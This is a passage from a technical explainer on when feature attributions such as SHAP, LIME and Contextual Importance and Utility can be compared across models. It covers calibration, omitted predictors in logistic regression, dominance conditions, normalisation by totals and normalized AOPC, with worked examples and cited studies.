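ReCalX lowered the worst error in all 16 tests, by 7 to 97 per cent. It can also change the ranking of features, even in log-odds. This is because a Shapley value averages a feature's effects across cases where few or many other features are known, and ReCalX rescales those effects by different amounts depending on how many are known.

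Decker and colleagues tested whether the new rankings were better by removing the top-ranked features, retraining the model and measuring how much its error rose. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33 per cent with the ReCalX ranking and 24 per cent with the original. The features ReCalX ranked highest were therefore harder to replace, but the original model did not necessarily rely on them more, since a retrained model can sometimes make up for a lost feature with a correlated one.

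Explanations also changed less when the input changed slightly. For KernelSHAP on one image model, the average change fell from 1.465 to 1.125. Temperatures above 1 usually shrink the attributions, so part of such a drop may come from the shrinkage alone, unless the measure is divided by the size of the explanation.

Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on how far miscalibration can distort an individual explanation. The mean squared difference from the explanation of a perfectly calibrated model is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

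2 × worst calibration error + √(8 · log(1/δ))

At 95 per cent confidence, the second term of the bound alone is 4.9. But Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference cannot exceed 4. The bound is therefore uninformative at that confidence level, and the evidence for ReCalX comes from the experiments.

These experiments compared explanations of the same model before and after recalibration. Recalibrating two models this way should bring their attributions closer to a common scale, but the attributions would then describe the recalibrated outputs, not the outputs of the models in use.

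### Omitted predictors in logistic models

Two perfectly calibrated models can give a feature different log-odds attributions because one of them has less information. Suppose an analyst has no data on x1 and fits a logistic regression on x2 alone. Half of the cases with x2 = 0 have a probability of 0.500 and half have 0.881, so the new model gives them all the average, 0.690. For cases with x2 = 1, it gives the average of 0.731 and 0.953, which is 0.842. The log-odds of these two averages are 0.802 and 1.672, so the coefficient of x2 is 0.870 instead of 1.

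Leaving out an independent predictor does not change the expected coefficients of the others in linear regression, but it does in logistic regression, where the smaller model fits probabilities averaged over the omitted predictor. Each person's log-odds still rise by 1 when x2 changes from 0 to 1, but the log-odds of the average probability rise by less.

If the omitted predictor is normally distributed, the approximation that Kumar and Chandran used for average probabilities also gives the size of the shrinkage:

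new coefficient ≈ old coefficient × √(λ / (λ + s²)), with λ = 8/π

Here s is the standard deviation of the omitted predictor's contribution to the log-odds. With s = 2, a coefficient of 1 becomes about 0.62.

SHAP values in log-odds have the same problem, because for a logistic regression they are proportional to the coefficient. The SHAP value of x2 = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.435 when x1 is left out of the model. If the omitted predictor were the normally distributed one, every log-odds attribution would be about 38 per cent smaller.

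Sociologists have argued about this for decades. Allison warned in 1999 that comparing logistic coefficients between groups, such as men and women, can mislead if unmeasured influences vary more in one group. Suppose a feature has a true coefficient of 1 in both groups, but the unmeasured influences have a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. The fitted coefficients would be about 0.85 and 0.62, so the feature would seem to matter more in the first group.

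Mood's *Logistic Regression* (2010) extended the warning to comparisons between samples, points in time and models with different predictors. A follow-up, *Logistic regression* (Mood, 2017), described a widespread change in how researchers report their results.

One alternative is the average change in probability. Seldon's *Kernel SHAP explanation for multinomial logistic regression models* recommends a version of it, the average marginal effect, for comparisons between models or groups. In the full running example, changing x2 from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.151 on average. In the model without x1, the same change raises it from 0.690 to 0.842, which is also an increase of 0.151 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities.

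SHAP values in probability have the same property on average. In the full model, x2 = 1 has an attribution of 0.056 when x1 = 1 and 0.096 when x1 = 0. The average is 0.076, as in the smaller model. The averages match whenever the omitted predictor is independent of the others and the smaller model gives the correct average probabilities. An individual's attributions can still differ between the models, and omitting a correlated predictor would change the averages too.

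Buis (2015) replied to Mood in *Logistic regression* that a probability measures how certain we are of an event given the information in the model. On this view, coefficients should change when that information changes.

Buis's view suits the explanation of a model better than Mood's does. Without x1, the model's probabilities range only from 0.690 to 0.842, and x2 moves its log-odds by 0.870, so SHAP describes that model correctly. However, the smaller attribution does not show that x2 has less influence on the outcome itself, which was the sociologists' concern.

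### The same feature in two models

In *Shapley in Context*, Dangxing Chen and Pengzhan Guo give a condition under which Shapley values correctly rank two models by the effect of one feature. As in the pairwise method of Xu and colleagues, absent features take their values from a single reference input. If changing the feature from its reference value to the instance's value raises model f's output at least as much as model g's, whatever values the other features have, then the feature's attribution is at least as large in f as in g. They call this property first-order monotonic dominance.

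The proof is short. Shapley values are linear, so the attribution in f minus the attribution in g is the attribution in a model whose output is f − g. That attribution is a weighted sum with one term for each set S of the other features:

[change in f when the feature joins S] − [change in g when the feature joins S]

The condition makes every term zero or positive, and the weights are positive, so the sum cannot be negative. The result extends to ordinary background data if both models use the same records and the condition holds with each record as the reference.

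Chen and Guo illustrate this with FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text. Their score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the model's probability of a positive tone minus its probability of a negative one. They use one statement about stable earnings for Amazon and another for Coca-Cola, and treat the score for each company as a separate model. The reference text omits "stable" and replaces "earnings" with "financial statement".

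| | Amazon | Coca-Cola |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the full statement | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Attribution of "stable" | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Attribution of "earnings" | 0.36 | 0.61 |

Chen and Guo explain that investors value stability in a mature company such as Coca-Cola but expect growth from a technology company. This is plausible, but the reference scores also differ. By local accuracy, the reference score is 0.61 − 0.74 = −0.13 for Amazon and 0.91 − 1.13 = −0.22 for Coca-Cola. Coca-Cola's attributions add up to 0.39 more than Amazon's, and 0.09 of that comes from Coca-Cola's lower reference score.

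The theorem also works in only one direction, so a larger attribution does not prove dominance. Suppose two models, f and g, each have two features. The first feature changes the output of f by 3 or −1, depending on the second, and always changes the output of g by 0.5. Its attribution is 1 in f and 0.5 in g, although it sometimes lowers the output of f. To claim dominance, an analyst has to compare the individual changes in the two models.

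### Dominance depends on the output scale

The condition compares a change in f with a change in g, so it assumes both are in the same units. If the Amazon score ran from −10 to 10, "earnings" would have an attribution of 3.6 for Amazon and 0.61 for Coca-Cola, and the ranking would reverse.

Common units are not enough to make the ranking independent of the scale. Take the running example and its copy with a temperature of 2, with (0,0) as the reference. In log-odds, x2 adds 1 in the original and 0.5 in the copy, whatever the value of x1, so the original dominates. In probability, x2 adds the following amounts:

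| | Original | Temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When x1 = 0 | 0.231 | 0.122 |
| When x1 = 1 | 0.072 | 0.087 |

Now neither model dominates the other. Dominance is unit-free only in the limited sense that rescaling both models in the same way preserves it. It is not order-invariant, because some increasing transformations do not preserve it.

Attributions may also not be comparable even when the scores share a 0-to-10 scale. Chen and Guo asked ChatGPT 5.2 to score the risks that Silicon Valley Bank and Wells Fargo disclosed in their annual reports, and divided each score among the same six headings. Both banks scored 10. Regulatory and legal risk had an attribution of 1.10 for Silicon Valley Bank and 2.04 for Wells Fargo, which Chen and Guo interpret as higher exposure at Wells Fargo.

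However, their instructions to the model were to give an empty report a score of 0 and use the whole scale for each bank. Two scores of 10 from separate requests therefore may not represent the same amount of risk. The attributions are evidence that regulation makes up a larger share of Wells Fargo's disclosed risk, but they are weaker evidence that the risk itself is greater.

### Different features in different models

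Chen and Guo then ask whether one could compare the importance of gross margin for Amazon with that of earnings for Tesla. They conclude that Shapley values do not support such comparisons in general. With two features and the reference (0,0), the attributions are:

x1 in f: ½ · [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½ · [f(1,1) − f(0,1)]

x2 in g: ½ · [g(0,1) − g(0,0)] + ½ · [g(1,1) − g(1,0)]

The natural counterpart of dominance is that changing x1 alone raises f by at least as much as changing x2 alone raises g. This condition covers only the first bracket in each line. In the second bracket, the other feature has already changed, which is x2 for f and x1 for g.

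For example, suppose x1 adds 2 to f on its own but nothing once x2 is present, and x2 adds 1 to g on its own but 5 once x1 is present. The condition holds, but x1's attribution in f is 1 and x2's attribution in g is 3.

If an analyst also required the second brackets to be in the same order, the attributions would be in that order too. The argument therefore does not rule out every comparison of this kind, but comparing each feature's effect on its own is not enough. The result would also depend on the two reference values. Replacing "earnings" with a vaguer phrase could change its attribution without any change to the reference for "gross margin", and there is no common unit for judging whether the two replacements are equally large.

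### Comparing two real models

Chen and Guo's most direct comparison of separately trained models uses a description of the Voleon Group, a hedge fund that relies on machine learning. They asked BART-Large-MNLI, an older language model, and ChatGPT 5.2 for the probability that the company belongs to the finance sector, and explained both probabilities using the same reference text.

| | BART-Large-MNLI | ChatGPT 5.2 |
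|---|---|---|
| Probability of finance | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| "Quantitative investment management" | +0.11 | +0.36 |
| "Artificial intelligence and machine learning" | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| "Trading strategies" | +0.06 | +0.10 |

The units, phrases and reference text are the same for both models, and the implied reference probabilities are close, at 0.17 and 0.20, so comparing the values helps explain why the predictions differ. The mention of artificial intelligence counts against finance in the older model but has almost no effect in ChatGPT. The values do not show whether ChatGPT is more sensitive to financial language in general or just more confident about this company.

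Other researchers have chosen not to compare the sizes of attributions. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, to extract 32,768 features from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to predict from these features whether a film review was positive.

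They explained the log-odds of the first classifier and the logit of the second, and they treated only the rankings within each classifier as comparable because, they say, the two outputs are on different scales. The logit of a two-class network is also a log-odds, so the units do match. Their caution is still justified, because the logistic regression had all 32,768 features and the network only 116, and the two had different penalties and SHAP routines. Any of these differences could change the sizes of the attributions.

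Rankings still allowed a useful comparison. Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each of the 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The rank correlation between the size of a feature's average SHAP value and the size of its measured effect was 0.256 for the logistic regression and 0.279 for the network. Multiplying all the SHAP values of either classifier by ten would not change these correlations. Both are low, so the SHAP values from both classifiers were only a weak guide to what drives GPT-2.

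In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) used data on 35,702 patients at three Japanese hospitals to develop a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a LightGBM model. Because only 10.9 per cent of patients had a complication, the training options included class weighting. They calibrated the probabilities with isotonic regression but computed SHAP values for the uncalibrated outputs, in log-odds for the logistic regression and raw margins for the tree models. They did not compare the sizes of the SHAP values across algorithms, and reported only that the patterns were broadly consistent, with low serum albumin, for instance, generally raising the predicted risk.

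This choice keeps the explanation close to what each model learned, but the attributions don't add up to the calibrated risk that a doctor would see. Isotonic regression also has flat steps, so a feature can move the raw margin without changing the calibrated risk.

The study also has two versions of each model. One uses only information from before the operation, and the other adds seven variables from during or shortly after it. Both logistic regressions have log-odds attributions for albumin, but the omitted-predictor problem would affect any comparison of their sizes. The added variables, such as the length of the operation, may also be correlated with albumin, which could separately change its coefficient.

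Calibration also varied between the hospitals. Multiplying a model's log-odds by the calibration slope and adding a constant matches them to the observed outcomes. For the logistic regression with all the variables, the slope was 0.899 for the three hospitals combined but 1.238 at one of them. If that hospital corrected its predictions by this slope, every attribution for the predicted log-odds would grow by 24 per cent, but the model would still rank the patients in the same order.

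## Does dividing by a total make the values comparable?

Dividing an attribution by a total from the same model removes the units, since dollars divided by dollars give a plain number. It does not correct for the nonlinear relationship between log-odds and probabilities, and it discards the overall size of the attributions.

### What each normalisation preserves

Analysts use several versions:

- A feature's share of one prediction is its attribution divided by the sum of the absolute attributions for that prediction.
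- A feature's share of a model is its mean absolute SHAP value divided by the sum of these means over all features.
- A standardised attribution is the attribution divided by the standard deviation, or the observed range, of the model's outputs.
- A rank keeps only the order of the features, usually by mean absolute SHAP.

All of these are unit-free. If the output f becomes a·f + b, with a positive, every SHAP value becomes a times as large, and a cancels:

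a·φ(i) / Σ a·|φ(j)| = φ(i) / Σ |φ(j)|

The mean absolute values, the standard deviation and the range also scale by a, and b affects none of them. Multiplying by a positive number preserves order, so the ranks stay the same. The same holds for LIME coefficients whenever they scale with the output.

None of the measures is order-invariant. The table gives the values for x1 and x2 at (1,1) in the running example and in its copy with a temperature of 2.

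| | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds, temperature 2 | Probability, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.131, 0.056 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.102, 0.048 |
| Share of the prediction | 67%, 33% | 70%, 30% | 67%, 33% | 68%, 32% |
| Divided by standard deviation | 0.89, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.32 | 0.89, 0.45 | 0.86, 0.40 |
| Divided by observed range | 0.33, 0.17 | 0.29, 0.12 | 0.33, 0.17 | 0.32, 0.15 |
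| Rank | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Dividing the log-odds by 2 is a change of units, so the two log-odds columns differ only in their raw attributions. The probability columns differ from both log-odds columns and from each other.

The differences are small here but can be large. In the squashing example from SHAP's documentation, feature A's share of the total is 8 per cent in log-odds and about 81 per cent in probability, and the features' ranks reverse. Shares for a whole model also change. In Kumar and Chandran's simulation with standard deviations of 5 and 1, the share of x1 is 83 per cent in log-odds and 87 per cent in probability.

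Standardised attributions preserve how far a prediction is from the average. At (1,1) the standardised log-odds values add up to 1.34, because the prediction is 1.34 standard deviations above the average. Absolute shares lose this information because they add up to 100 per cent for every prediction. However, standardised values depend on the population, so the same attribution looks smaller among customers whose predictions vary more. Dividing by the observed range is even less stable, because one extreme record can double the range.

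A feature's average share of individual predictions can also differ from its share of the model's mean attributions. Suppose x1 and x2 have attributions of 8 and 2 for one record, and 0.1 and 0.3 for another. x1's shares of the two predictions are 80 and 25 per cent, which average 52.5 per cent. Its share of the mean attributions is 78 per cent, because the first record contributes far more to the means.

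*Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The constant stays the same when the units change, so the result is no longer exactly unit-free. In the earlier house-price example, floor area contributed +60,000 dollars and bathrooms −15,000 dollars, and floor area's share is 80 per cent. With a constant of 0.001, the share stays at 80 per cent if the price is in dollars but falls to 79 per cent if it is in millions of dollars.

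*Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) divides by the largest score instead of the total, so the top feature always gets 1.0. *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability* (2026), which compares groups of open-source software projects, totals the positive and negative values separately before rescaling them. If an analyst divides the values of each sign by their own total, the house's two attributions become +100 and −100, although one was originally four times as large as the other in magnitude.

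### Separate models for people and language models

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, used shares to compare how people and language models decide to punish unfairness. In their game, a bystander sees one player split 30 points with another and can give up between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the splitter's earnings. The bystanders were 1,017 people and, for each of four language models, 1,017 simulated agents with matching personal profiles. Before each decision, the bystander gave one number for how positive their emotional state was (valence) and another for how intense it was (arousal).

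Liu and colleagues trained a separate XGBoost classifier on each group's decisions, with unfairness, cost, valence and arousal as features. They divided each SHAP value by the sum of the absolute SHAP values for that decision, then averaged the absolute shares over 61,020 decisions per group.

In the human group, unfairness had 34 per cent of the total, cost 31, valence 21 and arousal 14. Valence had the largest share for two reasoning models, o3-mini (43 per cent) and DeepSeek-R1 (41), while unfairness had the largest share for GPT-3.5 (54) and DeepSeek-V3 (37). Cost had between 11 and 28 per cent in the four language-model groups.

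Shares are useful here because they can remove a difference in scale between the classifiers. The classifiers predicted 77 per cent of human decisions correctly and 88 to 99 per cent of the language models' decisions. If people's choices depend more on influences outside the data, all the log-odds attributions in the human model will be smaller, as in Allison's warning about logistic coefficients. When those influences are independent of the features and roughly normal, they shrink every coefficient in a logistic regression by about the same factor, and that factor cancels in a share. For example, coefficients of 1 and 0.5 might fall to 0.62 and 0.31, but their ratio would still be 2.

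But the shares do not show that the language models give more weight to emotion, because their emotion ratings were also more extreme. After unfair splits, their average valence was 19 to 48 points lower than people's, on a scale from −100 to 100. A feature's SHAP value depends on both its weight and how far it is from its average, so a wider spread of ratings can raise valence's share even if the weight per point is the same. The splits and costs, by contrast, followed the same design in every group.

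The ratings also came after the bystander saw the split, so valence partly reflects unfairness. Some of the attribution to valence in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 may be due to the split itself.

The smaller share of cost is similarly ambiguous, since a share also falls when the attributions to other features grow. For cost, though, Liu and colleagues have separate evidence from their regressions, in which punishment generally varied less with cost in the language models than in people.

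Absolute shares also do not show the direction of a feature's effect. The features ranked in the same order for GPT-3.5 as for people, but a higher cost made GPT-3.5 more likely to punish and people less likely. To recover the direction, Liu and colleagues multiplied each bystander's average absolute share for a feature by the correlation between the feature and its signed share. The result for cost was −0.286 in people and +0.142 in GPT-3.5.

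### Seven classifiers, two output scales

*Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (Ombiro and Shibwabo, 2026) compares seven classifiers trained to detect shading on a solar installation in Réunion, using 20,800 records that included 17 episodes of deliberate shading. The SHAP values were in log-odds for logistic regression and XGBoost but in probabilities for the other five models. To compare them, Ombiro and Shibwabo divided each feature's mean absolute SHAP value by the total for its model.

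The voltage on the solar-panel side averaged 23 per cent of the total, followed by the day's cumulative energy (9 per cent) and the difference between grid and panel voltage (8 per cent). Panel voltage ranked first in four models (the decision tree, the random forest, XGBoost and the support vector machine), third for nearest neighbours, fourth for the neural network and fifth for logistic regression.

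Dividing by the total removes each model's units from these figures, but it does not put them on a common output scale. Logistic regression and XGBoost would have somewhat different shares, and perhaps different ranks, if the explainers returned probabilities. Ombiro and Shibwabo plan to recompute the values on one output scale. The finding that panel voltage ranks first in four models is still fairly secure, because three of the four already use the probability scale.

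The average of 23 per cent probably understates the role of voltage. Grid voltage hardly varies while the system is connected, so the voltage difference contains almost the same information as panel voltage. The two columns' shares add up to 31 per cent.

A feature can also have a large share without improving the predictions. In a later test, Ombiro and Shibwabo trained random forests on smaller sets of features and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Removing cumulative energy from the seven raw measurements raised the average score from 0.685 to 0.744, although scores varied widely between test sets. A model using only panel voltage scored 0.724, higher than any tuned model with all 29 features.

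Part of that success may come from how the data were sampled. The shading episodes all fell between 10:00 and 17:00, while many of the normal records came from early morning or late afternoon. The hour of day alone scored 0.44, so the shares may reflect the classifiers' use of the time of day as well as the shading.

### Ranks across models

Other researchers convert the shares to ranks and compare only the ranks. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) computes each feature's share in each of three models, ranks the features within each model and takes the median of the three ranks. Dividing by a total cannot change a ranking within a model, so the shares affect the result only where they break ties between equal medians.

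*Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026) also ranks features by mean absolute SHAP to remove differences in prediction scale, but all its models predict fibre diameter, so their SHAP values can already be in the same units. Ranking discards the sizes of the values, so a top feature that is barely ahead of the next one looks the same as one that is far ahead. The study's main point, that models with similar accuracy can rank the features differently, does not depend on those sizes.

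### Shares in a model that cannot predict

Shares add up to 100 per cent whether or not the model predicts anything. One example comes from *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* (Akaydın Gültürk and Genç, 2026), which used records of 225 women, 59 of whom had high-grade tumours, to test whether routine blood counts could predict the grade.

Akaydın Gültürk and Genç's main model, a penalised logistic regression on eight blood measures, had an AUC of 0.533. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-grade patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-grade one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they shuffled the grades and repeated the whole procedure, about a quarter of the runs did at least as well. A second model, which used age, albumin and the tumour marker CA-125, had an AUC of 0.687.

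For the SHAP analysis, they fitted a tree-based model to each set of features and explained it in log-odds. Dividing their mean absolute SHAP values by the totals gives these shares:

| Model | Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Age | 0.668 | 51% |
| Clinical | Albumin | 0.338 | 26% |
| Clinical | CA-125 | 0.315 | 24% |
| Blood counts | Eosinophil-to-lymphocyte ratio | 0.425 | 23% |
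| Blood counts | Neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio | 0.256 | 14% |
| Blood counts | Six other measures together | 1.176 | 63% |

Neither the blood-count rows nor the raw totals show that the blood-count features predict no better than chance. The attributions add up to 1.86 in the blood-count model and 1.32 in the clinical one, so the model with no demonstrated skill has the larger total.

The number of features also affects the comparison. CA-125 and the eosinophil ratio have very similar shares, but an even split would give each feature 33 per cent in the clinical model and 12.5 per cent in the other. CA-125 is therefore below the even split for its model, while the eosinophil ratio is well above the even split for its model.

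Akaydın Gültürk and Genç advise reporting attributions only after confirming that a model can discriminate and that its data mean what their labels suggest. In an earlier version of their analysis, one variable ranked high and seemed clinically plausible. They then found that the value they had read as a negative test result meant nobody had ordered the test.

### Changing shares and small totals

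A feature's share can rise because the other features have become less important. In the running example, x2 has a third of the log-odds total at (1,1). With the background data in which x1 equals 1 in 90 per cent of records, x2's share rises to 71 per cent, although its attribution is unchanged. Leaving x1 out of the model raises x2's share to 100 per cent, even though its attribution falls. Anyone who compares shares between models should report the raw totals beside them.

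Shares are also unstable when the total is small. Patel found that rerunning KernelSHAP typically changed the attribution of age by 0.00036 in probability. An increase of that size moves age's share from 50 to 50.1 per cent if its attribution is 0.1 out of a total of 0.2, but from 50 to 58 per cent if it is 0.001 out of 0.002. Averaging shares over many predictions gives these noisy shares as much weight as the others.

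Dividing by the signed sum, which is the prediction minus the baseline, is worse. Take three houses with one bathroom in the house-price model:

| Floor area | Attributions, dollars | Signed sum | Share of signed sum | Share of absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 m² | +14,000, −15,000 | −1,000 | −1,400%, +1,500% | 48%, 52% |
| 107.5 m² | +15,000, −15,000 | 0 | undefined | 50%, 50% |
| 108 m² | +16,000, −15,000 | +1,000 | +1,600%, −1,500% | 52%, 48% |

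One extra square metre reverses the sign of both shares of the signed sum, while the shares of the absolute sum barely move.

Small denominators cause the same problem in research on language models. *Query Circuits* (2025) evaluates circuits, small parts of a model meant to account for one of its answers. The usual score divides the change the circuit reproduces by the gap between the full model's results on two versions of a question. For one question the gap was only 0.12, and the circuit scored 2.15 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Another circuit scored −1.57. *Query Circuits* proposes a score based on the circuit's deviation from the full model, and this score gave both circuits zero.

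### Scores that delete features

Normalisation has also become an issue in testing whether explanations are accurate. A common test deletes features in the order of their attributions and records how far the output falls. With N features, the score is the average fall:

AOPC = (1/N) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x without the first i features) ]

The sum runs from i = 1 to N, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The score measures comprehensiveness (higher is better) if deletion starts with the most important feature, and sufficiency (lower is better) if it starts with the least important.

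Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed that the best possible score depends on the model as well as the explanation. They worked out the limits for four small models when every feature is 1:

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7·(x1 or x2) + 0.3·(x3 or x4) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
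| 0.7·(x1 and x2) + 0.3·(x3 and x4) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

In the first model, deleting the features in the correct order lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model depends mainly on x3, so its output falls by 0.7 after the first deletion and the average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second gets a better score. When a model joins a pair of features with "or", deleting one has no effect until the other is also deleted, which lowers the limits on the score.

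Edin and colleagues rescale the score between the two limits:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A perfect explanation then has a comprehensiveness of 1 in each of these models. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion, which is possible only for short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising.

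They tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on five text datasets. On short restaurant and business reviews, the upper limit of the score was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the limit for the first model but far below it for the second. The next table gives the rank correlation between the original and normalised scores, where 1 means the order did not change.

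| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods; the exception was sufficiency on SNLI. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared unnormalised scores across models, and those comparisons may not hold. Comparing methods within one model is safer, although some of those rankings also changed (correlations of 0.81 to 0.99).

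The method takes considerable computation. Processing a text of 512 word pieces took about ten minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, and AG-News needed a search 200 times as wide as the other datasets.

Normalized AOPC is unit-free, because multiplying the output by a constant multiplies the score and both its limits by that constant. But it can change under a nonlinear transformation of the output, even one that preserves order. For example, if a model's log-odds are 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3, all three features are 1, and an explanation wrongly ranks x2 above x1, its normalized comprehensiveness is 0.75 in log-odds and 0.89 in probability. Comparing two models' scores therefore still requires a common output scale.

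Later work has continued to use the original scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency with LIME and KernelSHAP to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects its explanations. A model with fewer layers may have different highest and lowest attainable scores, so a change in the score could come from those limits instead of the explanations. The scores lie between −1 and 1 for every model, but a given model may be able to reach only part of that range.

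*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes other choices that affect these scores. The original image version replaces regions with random pixels over a chosen number of steps, while a common text version deletes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. Normalising between a model's limits does not make scores from different deletion rules comparable, so both models must also be scored with the same rule.

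## Does a measure with a fixed range from 0 to 1 help?

A feature's share of the total attribution lies between 0 and 1, but it changes whenever the other attributions change. Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU) divides by the range of possible outputs instead. Kary Främling proposed the method in 1992 to explain the recommendations of decision-support systems, according to *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*. No paper on it appeared between 1996 and 2019, as Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021) note in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*.

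### Importance, utility and influence

CIU varies one feature of an instance while the others keep their values, and records the lowest and highest outputs that result. Främling (2022), in *Contextual Importance and Utility*, defines two measures from them:

- importance = (highest output − lowest output) / width of the full output range
- utility = (current output − lowest output) / (highest output − lowest output)

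A third measure, contextual influence, combines the two:

- influence = importance × (utility − reference)

The reference is a number between 0 and 1, by default 0.5.

The word "utility" comes from decision theory. A utility of 1 means that no other value of the feature would give a higher output. In a model of loan default, this makes the feature's current value the worst one for the applicant. A user who prefers low outputs, such as a house buyer looking at prices, can reverse the scale, which changes a utility of 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves importance the same.

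For the running example in probability, with a full range of 0 to 1, the results are:

| Instance | Feature | Reachable probabilities | Importance | Utility | Influence | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | x1 | 0.731 to 0.953 | 0.22 | 1 | +0.11 | +0.131 |
| (1,1) | x2 | 0.881 to 0.953 | 0.07 | 1 | +0.04 | +0.056 |
| (0,1) | x1 | 0.731 to 0.953 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.131 |
| (0,1) | x2 | 0.500 to 0.731 | 0.23 | 1 | +0.12 | +0.096 |

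The importance of x2 is 3.2 times as large at (0,1) as at (1,1), while its SHAP value is only 1.7 times as large. Importance is calculated with x1 held at its current value, so it shows the ceiling effect without the averaging that weakens this effect in SHAP.

The log-odds range from 0 to 3, and on this scale x1 has an importance of 0.67 and x2 has an importance of 0.33 at all four points. For any linear model whose features can vary freely, a feature's importance is the absolute value of its weight times the width of its range, divided by the sum of these products over all features.

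### An important feature with a SHAP value of zero

Främling's main argument for CIU is that SHAP and LIME measure influence, which people mistake for importance. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) illustrates the difference with a student's average grade. A course's credits determine its importance, and the student's grade in it determines its utility. The course has an influence only once someone compares that grade with a reference, such as other students' average.

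Främling tested this on the function 0.4·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.2·x3 + 0.1·x4, with every feature at its average of 0.5. The exact SHAP values are all zero, while the contextual importances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* calls the SHAP result a "null explanation".

A SHAP value of zero is still correct as an explanation of why this prediction differs from the average, but it doesn't show whether changing the feature could change the output. Several participants in Xuan and colleagues' interviews read SHAP values as if they showed this. Importance and utility do show it, for one feature at a time. At (0,1), x1 has an importance of 0.22 and a utility of 0, so changing it would raise the probability by 22 percentage points.

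Importance also doesn't depend on how common each feature value is. Two banks that use the same credit model with different customers would get the same importances for an applicant if they used the same ranges for each feature and the output.

A drawback of the measure is that it gives a very rare value as much weight as a common one. In the squashing example from SHAP's documentation, feature A can raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.731, and feature B can raise it from 0.5 to almost 1. The measure therefore gives A an importance of 0.23 and B an importance of 0.50, although only 6 per cent of records have the value of B that produces this increase. SHAP ranks A first when it explains the probability.

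Importance can also miss features that duplicate each other. Främling's 2022 paper includes a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is 1. When both are 1, changing just one has no effect, so both importances are zero and the utilities are undefined. SHAP would give each feature 0.125 if each were 1 in half the background records, independently of the other. CIU can vary the two features together, which gives the pair an importance of 1, but the analyst has to know which features to group.

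### The choice of reference

Contextual influence again requires choosing a reference value. Patil and Främling (2023), in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, suggest 0 instead of 0.5 for detecting computer intrusions, where a warning sign can only increase suspicion. With a reference of 0, the influence of x1 at (0,1) changes from −0.11 to 0.

*Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* sets the reference for contextual influence to the average predicted probability to match SHAP's reference, but the two are not equivalent. SHAP compares the prediction with the average probability itself, which is 0.766 in the running example, whereas contextual influence compares it with a point 76.6 per cent of the way up each feature's own reachable range, which differs between features. With this reference, the influences at (1,1) are 0.052 and 0.017, compared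 with SHAP values of 0.131 and 0.056.

### The Titanic and Adult experiments

Främling's 2023 paper compares the methods on two real datasets. A random forest predicts who survived among 2,179 people aboard the Titanic, and a boosted model predicts who earned more than $50,000 a year in Adult, a set of 30,162 census records. Främling averaged each measure over 500 randomly chosen people and repeated this 50 times. He also computed permutation importance, which is the rise in a model's error after shuffling one feature. The table gives each feature's percentage of the total, with the spread over the 50 runs.

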